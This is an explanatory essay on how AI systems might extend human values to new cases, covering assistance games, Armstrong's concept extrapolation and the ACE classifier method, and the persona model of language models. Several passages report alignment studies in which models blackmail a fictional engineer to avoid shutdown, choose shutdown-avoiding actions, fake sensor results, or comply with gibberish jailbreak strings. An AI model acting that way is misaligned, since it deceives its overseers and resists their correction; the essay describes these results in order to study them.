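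Researchers who add biases to a model one at a time may leave out an important one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour resource rationality, which explains many apparent errors as sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, the user's hasty approvals deserve less weight than decisions she thought about for longer, so the lower β on a Friday follows from a general principle. The principle also limits which errors a system may attribute to her. Some such limit is necessary, because Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have shown that a preference for simple explanations cannot by itself separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

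### Assistance games

When the assistant learned from a hurried choice, it lied about the restaurant because its only options were to lie or do nothing. There was a 57% chance that honesty mattered, and in that case a reliable answer from the user would have prevented a loss of 1. Asking her was therefore worth about 0.57 to her, and the assistant would have done better to ask unless the interruption caused a greater loss.

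*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the task as a game, now often called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot therefore has a reason to learn about θ, and the person has a reason to teach it, without anyone programming either behaviour. The definition also avoids a problem with plain imitation, where a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning could start wanting coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot should get her the coffee instead.

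Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two players can act optimally by basing their choices only on the current state of the world and the robot's beliefs about θ. The robot doesn't have to remember what led to those beliefs. This makes the best joint strategy much easier to compute than in cooperative games generally, though computing it can still be very hard.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also proves that acting as if the robot weren't there is not always best for a person. In its example, a person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

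Say θ is 0.51, so she likes paperclips slightly better. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, a robot that treats her as an expert doing the task can infer only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands the signal will make 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 46.92 to 51.

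People often make choices in order to teach. A user might reject a harmless fib, for example, to make sure the assistant learns not to lie. A system that assumes every choice is an efficient pursuit of what she wants will misread her, but a system that expects teaching will misread people who aren't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the two mistakes and proves that, in any game with shared payoffs, a robot that takes a teaching person literally does better than a robot that expects teaching from a person who isn't teaching. Taking people literally is therefore the safer mistake, at least within the paper's formalism.

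For value generalisation, the most useful feature of assistance games is that the robot stays uncertain where it lacks evidence. The forum commenter's plan to ask about contested cases depends on this uncertainty. However, the basic game assumes that the person has a fixed θ, that she already knows it, and that the robot's prior includes it. In the unfamiliar cases that worried the forum author, she may have no settled answer. If the robot treats her improvised reply as a report of θ, it will become confident about a preference she did not have before it asked. Tests of assistance-game agents in small simulated worlds do not address this problem, because the programmer sets θ.

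### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that AI systems need models of people, but deny that those models should recover preferences. They object to assumptions they call preferentist, including that people approximately maximise a reward function and that an aligned system should satisfy a person's preferences as fully as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main argument is that without knowing a person's reasons, we are unlikely to model how her preferences extend to new options in ways she would endorse. A preference, in the technical sense, is only an ordering of two options. If the user prefers Thursday's appointment to Tuesday's, she may object to the lie or just dislike Tuesdays, and the ordering is the same either way. They propose to model choice in three stages. A person evaluates the options under concepts such as honesty or convenience, weighs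 these evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides.

A defender of reward functions can answer that honesty and convenience could be inputs to the reward, each with its own weight, as in the toothache calculation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see some merit in this, but think it simplifies too much. Judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it. This objection is weaker against a large neural network, which can in principle learn to compute complicated inputs.

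Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a single reward number implies that any two options are comparable. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. If she is torn, she might choose either with equal probability, which under the Bradley-Terry formula would imply that she values them equally. But if she did, a small extra payment for moving should make her prefer to move, and it may well not.

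Rewards that depend only on the present situation also represent promises poorly, since whether an act breaks a promise depends on what someone said earlier. Utility functions over whole histories can represent this, but they are too flexible. If a person buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else explains her behaviour perfectly but doesn't help predict her next purchase.

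Preferences also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so a system aligned to their preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Such a system could also satisfy people by changing what they want. One reply is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew more and had thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution that covers changes due to learning. It gives no way to choose between old and new values when someone's values really change, as a new parent's might, because neither set is better informed.

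They would instead align a system with standards suited to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that RLHF already does something like this, since the people who compare outputs usually judge how well a response follows instructions or avoids harm, not what they would personally like. A reward model may therefore be a reasonable guide within that context and a poor one outside it. They think reward learning is fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people generally know how to trade cost against quality in those tasks.

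These are philosophical arguments, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review and research agenda that does not try to settle any one claim. Later work has largely taken up the criticism. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also questions the assumption that a system aligned with preferences is aligned with values. *Position* (2026), whose full title calls for aligning AI with "our aspirations, not our flaws", rejects preferences as the target too, but disputes the remedy. It argues that even coherent preferences often cause social harm, and that stakeholders who negotiate the standards, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, may build their existing harmful values into them.

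Developers who aim for standards of good assistance instead of preferences still need a model of how people choose. They would learn those standards from people's judgements, and people who judge in a hurry, or without seeing what the assistant did, will get standards wrong just as they get preferences wrong. But the criticism does point to a real gap. Neither the Boltzmann model nor its richer successors describe how people apply honesty or helpfulness to a case that nobody has judged yet.

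## The case for building value generalisation in explicitly

Stuart Armstrong, whose research agenda prompted the 2019 exchange, wants AI systems to have an explicit mechanism for extending people's concepts to cases nobody has judged. He worked on this at Aligned AI, an Oxford start-up, and proposed a research programme on value generalisation in 2026.

### When a concept comes apart

The programme is a response to model splintering, a change in an agent's picture of the world that leaves its old goals ill-defined. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. People could once define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Medicine then separated these features, and a police AI that kept the old definition would arrest heart transplant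 surgeons. According to the primer, every concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features, so any of them can splinter.

Armstrong calls the remedy concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Value generalisation is concept extrapolation applied to concepts that people's values depend on.

A concept can have more than one reasonable successor. Armstrong told AXRP that the everyday idea of temperature leads both to a quantity in physics and to the science of how warmth feels. His favourite moral example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the men who wrote the phrase did not have in mind. He also said that no theory guarantees either success or failure with human values.

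He distinguishes three ways for an AI to deal with new situations. In naive generalisation, it keeps applying its existing categories. In guided generalisation, it does the same, but people keep catching and correcting its mistakes. In explicit generalisation, the AI can extend its concepts robustly by itself, so human oversight is useful but not essential.

A user has told her assistant not to bother her family at weekends, and on a Saturday it gets a message from the software that runs her father's care home. A naive assistant might reply at once because software isn't family, even if the reply sets off an alert in her father's room. A guided assistant would do the same until she complained and its developers retrained it. An explicit assistant would notice that the rule doesn't clearly cover this case, and would either work out that the rule was meant to protect her father's rest or ask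 her.

### The formal sketch

Armstrong describes an agent's world model as a set of features F, with a probability distribution Q over their values. The features are whatever the agent uses to plan. A doctor on a walk might sort rocks only by whether they are in the way, while a geologist would need a much richer set of features. Goals such as saving lives refer to features in the world model, so the agent's utility function V is a function of F.

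Let U be a utility function over the real environments the agent might face. The features are useful for maximising U if there is a utility function V over those features such that policies that do well on V also do well on U, and policies that do badly on V also do badly on U. The agent can then plan entirely inside its model.

A splintering replaces F, Q or both. The agent can't observe this directly, and has to infer it from anomalies in its history of observations, h. Empirical generalisation is a map to a better model:

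(F, Q), h → (F′, Q′)

The new features must again be useful for pursuing the original goal. Value generalisation must also carry the utility function across:

(F, Q, V), h → (F′, Q′, V′)

The extra term matters in a boat-racing game where an agent discovers that circling forever earns the most points. An accurate model should include that fact, but V′ should also reflect that circling isn't what the designers wanted when they rewarded points.

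The notation specifies what a solution has to do, but not how to find V′ or what makes one V′ better than another. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said that an earlier version, which used category theory, might be useful only as a thinking tool. It was general enough to cover both toy cases where extrapolation succeeds and toy cases where it fails, and he expected experiments to settle more than theory would.

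### Why patches and scale might not be enough

Armstrong's first premise is that nobody can formally define values such as preventing suffering for all possible futures.

His second premise is that optimisation will steer a system towards the cases where the definitions fail. Suppose an assistant's learned score is right for 99% of the available plans, and none of those plans scores above 10, but errors push some of the other 1% up to 20. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose a wrongly scored one every time, whereas random picks would rarely do so.

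Armstrong spent years on separate safeguards to contain the damage, and now thinks they either have very limited uses or depend on the same undefined concepts. For example, researchers can make an AI indifferent to being switched off. It then has no reason to prevent this, but it might still melt down the off-button to make a commemorative coin. To respect the button's purpose, the AI would need to generalise it. Asking an informed and uncoerced person has a similar difficulty, because someone must decide which details she needs and what counts as pressure.

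Developers can patch each failure they find, but Armstrong sees no reason to expect that enough patches will suddenly produce correct generalisation. With greater scale, an AI might learn how people would extend their values without adopting those values as its goals. Armstrong argues that an explicit mechanism solves this problem because developers can build it into the AI's goals from the start.

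The premises make a good case that an aligned AI must generalise values well, but they don't show that developers must build this ability separately. General training would also satisfy the first two premises if it produced this ability. The case depends mostly on the argument about goals, which also has a gap. Developers already use reward models as training signals, so they could connect a better general-purpose model of human judgement to an agent's goals in the same way. Armstrong needs to show that an explicit mechanism would make this connection more reliable, and so far he has argued for this but not demonstrated it.

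### Recognising, selecting and extending

Armstrong plans to build the mechanism in three stages, starting with recognising which new features of a situation matter to values. Every situation is new in some respect. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, pointed out that the Bitcoin blockchain gets longer almost every day, so a system could in principle treat each day as a possible reason for someone's wishes about her bank balance to reverse. Armstrong answered that a system should assume preferences haven't changed unless something suggests they have, and that people easily tell which changes are relevant. An AI that could reproduce this judgement could stop and ask when it meets a relevant change, and Armstrong thinks this would be a useful product even before the other two stages are built.

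The second stage is selecting the concepts that are relevant to the new situation. Armstrong tested the language model Claude with a disguised version of the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. The prompt described a listener who seizes one of "his fellows", a small, pale and rather stupid individual, and argues that it isn't human. Claude recognised the similarity to the story but took the individual to be a person.

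Armstrong concludes that the model reasoned well about a description it should have questioned. But a single prompt is weak evidence, and he admits this one was misleading. Many human readers would also have assumed that a listener's fellow was a person.

In the final stage, the AI extends the values themselves and needs less and less human help. Armstrong thinks language models are already good at weighing concepts once someone has chosen the right ones. He believes people recognise novelty and choose concepts largely by instinct, and cites the psychologist Gary Klein's work on expertise.

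### Training classifiers to disagree

The experiments behind the programme address the narrower problem of how a system can discover two concepts that coincide throughout the training data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the spurious ratio as the share of examples on which a spurious rule agrees with the true one. In the assistant's first year this ratio was 1, because no proposal that saved time involved a lie.

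Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed a method called DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their example, a classifier trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand might learn to distinguish either the animals or the backgrounds. DivDis trains a network with several outputs, or heads, that must all fit the labelled images but give different answers on unlabelled images from a new setting. DivDis then obtains labels for the images where the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, and keeps the head that gets them right.

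The difficulty is in choosing what kind of disagreement to reward. If a head simply reversed another's answers on the new images, the two would disagree completely while using the same feature. DivDis therefore minimises the mutual information between heads, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's:

objective = error on labelled data + λ₁ × mutual information on new data + λ₂ × a penalty for one-sided answers

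λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term, and the last term stops a head from giving every new image the same label. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) presents a related method, D-BAT, that pushes for as much disagreement as possible on the new data.

Aligned AI's method is the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published its loss function. ACE looks for the new cases on which two heads already disagree most and trains them to disagree there more confidently. If the heads give probabilities p₁ and p₂ of approval, the chance that the first approves and the second rejects is p₁(1 − p₂). For the cases where this is highest, ACE adds the loss

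−log p₁ − log(1 − p₂)

and it treats the opposite disagreement in the same way.

Suppose the assistant has 1,000 unlabelled proposals from its new banking work. The developers assume that the two concepts disagree on at least 10% of them, so ACE selects the 100 on which they most likely disagree. One proposal is a lie that would save time. The first head assigns it a 0.6 probability of approval and the second assigns 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.87. If training moves these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, the loss falls to 0.10 and the heads distinguish "saves time" from "saves time honestly" much more clearly, though both must still fit the original record.

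The assumed 10% is a lower bound on what Daniels and colleagues call the mix rate, the share of new cases on which the concepts disagree. They prove that, with two heads, the correct pair of concepts minimises ACE's disagreement loss if and only if this bound is no higher than the true rate. The correct pair minimises DivDis's loss only if the concepts are statistically independent in the new data, which for evenly balanced concepts means disagreeing half the time. It minimises D-BAT's loss only if the concepts always disagree. ACE's assumption is the most realistic of the three for an assistant that occasionally has the opportunity to lie.

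The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right pair, since other pairs can reach the same minimum. And if none of the 1,000 proposals involves a lie, nothing in the loss separates honesty from saving time.

### What the methods have achieved

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds, after removing every training image in which a bird appeared against the wrong background. On the worst combination of bird and background, DivDis was 82.4% accurate, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. With four labels from the new setting, it beat two other methods that used 128. It also identified tumours in images from an unfamiliar hospital with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best rival method.

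DivDis did less well on celebrity faces, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. Three rival methods scored between 64.4% and 81.1% when researchers could tune them with group labels, but all three scored below DivDis without those labels.

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six image, text and toy datasets. ACE did best when the assumed mix rate was slightly below the true one, and poorly when it was too high. On the original Waterbirds, which includes some birds on the wrong background, ACE with a bound of 0.5 scored 70.9% on the worst group and DivDis scored 67.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between DivDis's runs. Ordinary training scored 51.1%. ACE was clearly better at learning the background as a second concept, scoring 90.7% against DivDis's 72.9%.

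In the comparison across six datasets, the researchers used test labels to match each head to a concept. The scores therefore measure how well the heads learned the two concepts, but not whether a user would pick the right one.

Aligned AI also recreated the machine-learning folk tale of a tank detector that learned to recognise cloudy weather because all its photographs of tanks were taken on a cloudy day. Armstrong reports that ACE separated darkness from tanks. He adds that a modern image model would probably pass the same test just by having seen enough tanks and forests, which he doesn't count as generalising to new situations. Someone who only wants a working tank detector has little reason to care about the distinction, but it matters for values if no training set covers the important situations.

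Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE on CoinRun, where getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end coincide in training. They let their agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and save images from the first 50 time steps, without any reward information. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. A person could then look at a high-scoring image for each candidate and choose the coin. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

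It got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, about a fifth more than the standard agent's 59.13%. Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement because they count only each agent's margin over a crude baseline that always moves right. A "prudent" version, which skipped the human choice and maximised the average of both candidates, got the coin in 65.42% of levels.

ACE's developers ran these tests themselves, in one game, with an algorithm that was proprietary at the time. They don't report results for an agent trained on the new levels with the true reward, so we can't tell how many of the remaining failures were due to a lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues had already greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in a few training levels. ACE's advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand that the coin's position matters, though the agent still needs access to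 the new levels.

The test closest to overseeing a real AI concerns measurement tampering, where an AI makes a bad outcome look good to the sensors that monitor it. Daniels and colleagues trained small language models to tell real successes from faked ones in two datasets. A technique that looks directly for evidence of tampering did best on both. ACE came within one percentage point of it on one dataset and beat the simpler methods on the other. ACE did not use the untrustworthy measurements, which could be an advantage against an AI that leaves no trace of failed attempts. However, whether a measurement was faked has a definite answer, unlike many disputes about values.

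### How explicit the method is

ACE and DivDis both train networks with ordinary gradient descent and a changed objective. Armstrong himself told AXRP that "relatively standard gradient descent methods" were enough for the image work. The term that rewards disagreement does not refer to people. The procedure also resembles the forum commenter's plan to ask people about contested cases. An advocate of general methods could fairly claim these results as support.

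People supply knowledge through the labels, the unlabelled data and the final choice between heads. In Armstrong's example, an image shows one handwritten zero above another. People see two features, the upper and lower digits, but a network could also classify the image by any single curve. Unlabelled images that pair a zero with a one show the system that the digits can vary separately. For values, somebody would have to supply unlabelled cases in which the honest action is not the convenient one, and enough of them for the heads to learn the difference.

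Even then, Daniels and colleagues warn, the heads can disagree about unrelated features as long as both still fit the labelled data. The assistant might learn "saves time" and "saves time on weekdays", and it would learn nothing about lying by asking about the difference.

Averaging the candidates, as the prudent agent did, is a poor substitute for asking the right question. In CoinRun, an agent can often satisfy both candidates by collecting the coin on its way to the right. But in the restaurant example, the lie's average value under the two candidates is 0.5, so a prudent assistant would lie. Armstrong acknowledges that combining values works badly when they directly oppose each other.

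### Objections and replies

One reader of the 2026 proposal asked what the research would involve, and whether it meant training language models on transcripts of people reasoning about unfamiliar moral problems. Armstrong said it did not, but he would not share all the details, so it is clearer what he rejects than what he would build. He expects transcripts to help in the final stage, but compares them to books on social skills, which mainly help people who already have some ability.

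Another reader doubted that there was a fundamental gap, since the failure with the plucked chicken might disappear once a system could see the scene. Armstrong agreed that a good scene-describing system would fix that case, but he expects it to fail somewhere else, as self-driving cars do when they meet something unfamiliar and need human help. He also recognises that this kind of evidence is weak, because a steady supply of patched failures can be read as either progress or a persistent defect. Another critic argued that models trained on human text already absorb human values along with human psychology.

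When someone asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions served its moral goals, Armstrong replied that a good theory of generalisation would let developers test, and to some extent prove, that the system generalises values at least as well as any human would. Making that comparison requires a standard for judging how well a human has generalised a value, and no agreed standard exists where people dispute how the value should generalise.

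A comment on Armstrong's earlier work raised a practical problem with asking people what they meant. An image classifier can show someone two pictures, but an advanced AI might discover a split between two abstract concepts that no person understands. The AI could use its own intelligence to phrase the question, but it would already need the goal of finding out what the person meant, so the method would no longer be an independent safeguard. Armstrong's second stage is supposed to produce well-chosen questions, but he has not published a method for such concepts.

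The research could also make AI more dangerous. Armstrong thinks any mechanism that carries values into a new world model will probably improve the model too, because the system must learn how the relevant features relate and how an agent could exploit them. One commenter expected his work to add little to capabilities, but Armstrong was less sure. He argues for starting early, so that any gain comes while systems are weaker and easier to correct. He says this applies even if he is wrong about the limits of current AI, because the work would be more urgent if systems were already learning to generalise by themselves.

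He is seeking funding and collaborators, and leans towards a company over an academic programme. He worries that others would ignore published alignment techniques or take only the parts that improve capabilities, while a company could protect its research and sell assistants that people trust with more of their affairs. He admits that investors would push for the release of profitable but risky work, and proposes an ethics board with the power to withhold it. Secrecy would make his claims harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders can check the image and text experiments in the published version of ACE, although its authors describe it as "patent pending" and Aligned AI partly funded the work.

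## The case that human text already supplies a model of people

The proposals to model human choice and human concepts both assume that somebody has to build a model of people. A third view is that language models already have one. A network can't predict human writing well without predicting what people want, believe and object to, so it learns one without anyone specifying it. Later training only has to select from that model.

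### Characters learned from text

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of books, articles, forum threads and code. Post-training then uses examples, comparisons and rewards to turn it into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an account of how the two stages fit together, credited largely to earlier writers. In one example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story, the network needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. On this account, pretraining therefore produces a repertoire of characters, or personas, modelled on real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished product behaves.

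The account also predicts that training on a response will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, which is roughly Bayes' rule applied to personas. Suppose scrupulous secretaries outnumber unscrupulous ones in human text by nine to one, and either kind would have made every proposal the assistant made in its first year. Because that record fits both kinds equally well, the odds stay at nine to one in favour of honesty, based on other people's writing, and the assistant probably won't invent a toothache.

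If the assistant then lies in one training example, which a scrupulous secretary would do 1% of the time and an unscrupulous one 50%, the odds fall to 0.18 to one, and the probability of the scrupulous character drops from 90% to about 15%. Real training adjusts weights and may not follow this arithmetic, but a similar effect would help explain why fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples can undo good behaviour much more widely.

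One critic of Armstrong's 2026 proposal relies on this account. If the personas copy human psychology, the critic argues, their values should extend to about as many situations as people's do, and they should become uncertain where a person would stop and think. The critic doesn't expect perfection, because people evolved among neighbours who remembered cheats, and so they care a great deal about being known as reliable and behave somewhat worse when nobody is watching. On this view, an AI would be about as well aligned as a person unless post-training makes it worse. That may not be good enough for an assistant with access to a user's bank account, since users delegate errands so that they don't have to watch.

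### Evidence for personas

In one experiment that Marks and colleagues review, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's answer with a remark about hiding a secret goal, and the model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example from discussions of AI takeover, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that goal.

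The internal activity of networks also provides evidence. Researchers can break this activity into features, which are patterns that respond to particular concepts. Some features are active when people in the training text are secretive or sarcastic, and when researchers strengthen these features, the Assistant becomes secretive or sarcastic too. Marks and colleagues warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those created by post-training, in which case pretraining features would be overrepresented among those researchers find.

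Some model behaviour doesn't resemble any persona. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and certain strings of near-gibberish make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues compare these cases to an author who lacks the skill to write a character properly. This may be right, but it makes their account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour supports it and much inhuman behaviour is treated as a bug. They say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against it. They are also unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in these models.

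### Copying what nobody thought to specify

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, gave the AXRP podcast a more general argument for copying people instead of describing them. If you want to reproduce a painting and know exactly which properties matter, a photograph will match them best. If you don't know, it is better to have someone paint another one. The colours will be less accurate, but the new painting may partly match the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint, which you hadn't thought to ask for. Pope thinks engineers can usually train for whatever they can measure, so his main worry is the aspects of human values that nobody has noticed.

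One such aspect is which plans occur to people. Someone who wants to get her mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters, not of an explosion that throws out her mother's body. Her values shape the list of plans before she compares them. A model that proposed plans as people do would share this bias without anyone listing the plans to avoid. But it would also propose the dishonest plans that occur to people, such as inventing a toothache.

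Filan made the related point that the plans people think of also reflect habit and convenience. Pope answered that people endorse some parts of their planning more than others, partly because of what other people approve of. Text contains evidence of what people endorse, but it also contains their habits.

Pope proposes copying the process by which people form values, but their writing is only a product of that process. He still thinks language models and people learn in similar ways, because the brain mostly learns to predict its sensory input, with some learning from reward on top, much as a model is pretrained and then fine-tuned. If the similarity is only loose, training on text is closer to copying the product than the process.

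### How well the learned model predicts people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared five language models from 2024 with records of human decisions. In the first test, they had the models predict people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems from a large dataset. They then compared the predictions with what people chose and with the rule of always taking the gamble worth more on average.

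When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94. People's choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48, and with GPT-4o's predictions at 0.61. More capable models generally followed the rule more closely, with correlations ranging from 0.57 for the smallest model to 0.94 for GPT-4o. The pattern was similar when the models estimated what share of people would choose each gamble, and when they chose for themselves. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

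The richer human models were designed to avoid this mistake. A model that expects the user to maximise her average winnings would fail to predict that she turned down an even chance of winning £60 or losing £40. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may be part of the cause, since editors remove many errors of reasoning before books and articles are published.

In the second test, the models worked backwards from choices to preferences. They ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item. For example, someone who gives up two sweets to take another shows a stronger preference for it than someone who gives up nothing. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for electric shocks. People also treat others as nearly rational when they interpret choices, so the models reproduced human judgement here, including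 its main error.

For value generalisation, the second result is encouraging if the aim is to predict what people would say about a case. But a system that uses its learned model to infer what a hurried user wants may take her approvals too literally, and human reviewers who share the model's assumption may not notice. One test used small gambles and the other used sweets and shocks, so neither is close to a moral question.

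The evidence on newer models is less direct. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models with experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but in tasks about beliefs the advanced large models often answered rationally. The newer models' own choices may therefore have moved closer to people's on some tasks, but this doesn't show how they predict other people's choices, since people choose irrationally and still expect everyone else to be rational. Priyadarshini's brief news item, *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, reports a study in which models still overestimated people's rationality in strategic situations. Further training on recorded choices can help, and researchers have done this on a large scale with Centaur, a language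 model fine-tuned on psychology experiments.

### Text about AI systems

If an assistant is a character that a network learned from text, changing the text should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four language models of 6.9 billion parameters. The first trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

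The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these scenarios, and the researchers kept back another 1,503. Before post-training, the models chose the bad action at these rates:

| Training text | Scenarios similar to the documents | Scenarios kept back |
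|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text, so post-training had not erased the documents' effect. Adding these documents only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Without that instruction, the post-trained models chose the bad action 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively.

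The results for documents about bad AIs are mixed. After post-training, the model that had seen such documents throughout pretraining did better than the one trained on ordinary text, and only some models that saw them late in training stayed worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. Marks and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that malign examples in pretraining make the finished assistant more malign.

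These models were small and answered two-option questions, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the pretraining with different random seeds. The post-training safety data also mostly covered toxic content and dangerous requests, so pretraining might add less for a developer whose post-training directly targeted deception and power-seeking. The good documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

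The study is good evidence that text shapes an AI's character, but weaker evidence that existing human text is enough. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action in at least 40% of the scenarios, and the improvement came from millions of documents that the researchers generated. Marks and colleagues also recommend new text, because human writing has few examples of some traits they want in an AI, such as comfort with being switched off or the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself. Their approach needs no mathematical model of people, but someone still has to decide what counts as good behaviour in situations people have never faced.

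### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

The main objection is Armstrong's point that an AI can know people's values without adopting them. The same pretrained network can portray an honest secretary or a fraudster, for example. It needs to understand honesty to portray either, so better knowledge of human values also improves its portrayal of villains.

Defenders reply that post-training can connect this knowledge to behaviour, and they have some evidence. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a test in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further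 experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

They also trained a model on conversations in which it advised users about the users' own ethical dilemmas. This reduced bad behaviour in several such tests to about 1%. They achieved the same reduction with text modelled closely on the tests, but used 28 times as much of it. Learning to reason well about other people's choices therefore improved the model's behaviour when it had to act itself.

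But the connection was incomplete. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this difference to mean that the models had not fully adopted the Claude persona. They acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

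### Whether alignment or capabilities generalise further

The other objection concerns situations that no human text describes. Researchers usually debate whether an AI's good behaviour or its abilities will extend further beyond training. Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge expect good behaviour to extend further, because people find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague already knows she is against making one. An AI that learned her preferences would therefore have guidance about actions well beyond its abilities.

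Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the opposite. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who reviewed the dispute in 2025, explains their worry with a story about a designer who made human beings 100,000 years ago. She wanted them to pass on their genes, so she gave them a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex, which worked well in Africa at the time. Then people invented ice cream and contraception. Their brains had hardly changed, but in the world they had created, the old drives no longer served her purpose.

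Byrnes thinks an AI could give itself new options and concepts if it can generate ideas, pick out the good ones and keep building on them without help. Neither its training nor any human text would cover these new options and concepts. He accepts that an AI may understand what people want, but doubts whether its motivation to act on that understanding would survive such changes.

Critics of the story say that AI developers have much better tools than the designer. Genes can't encode a concept as complicated as reproductive fitness, but a language model can represent and explain it. Developers also choose what to reward, which makes them more like dog breeders than like natural selection, and most dogs get on well with people, though an extremely intelligent dog might still prefer ideal owners to real ones. A motive that refers to a concept such as honesty should also generalise further than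 one tied to a sensation such as sweetness. Byrnes grants that aiming at learned concepts could work better than the designer's method, but he knows of no precedent for a concept that stays fixed as a goal while the system repeatedly revises its understanding of the world.

Another reply is that models improve gradually, so developers can correct each generation before they train the next. Byrnes answers that this works while people supply every improvement, but that humanity went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by learning, with essentially the same brains. In 2025 he judged that publicly available models did not yet have this kind of open-ended learning to any significant degree, though he warned that this could change quickly. He thinks we can infer little about models that learn this way from the good behaviour of models that don't. This caution is reasonable, but it means his side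 of the dispute makes few predictions that anyone can check in advance.

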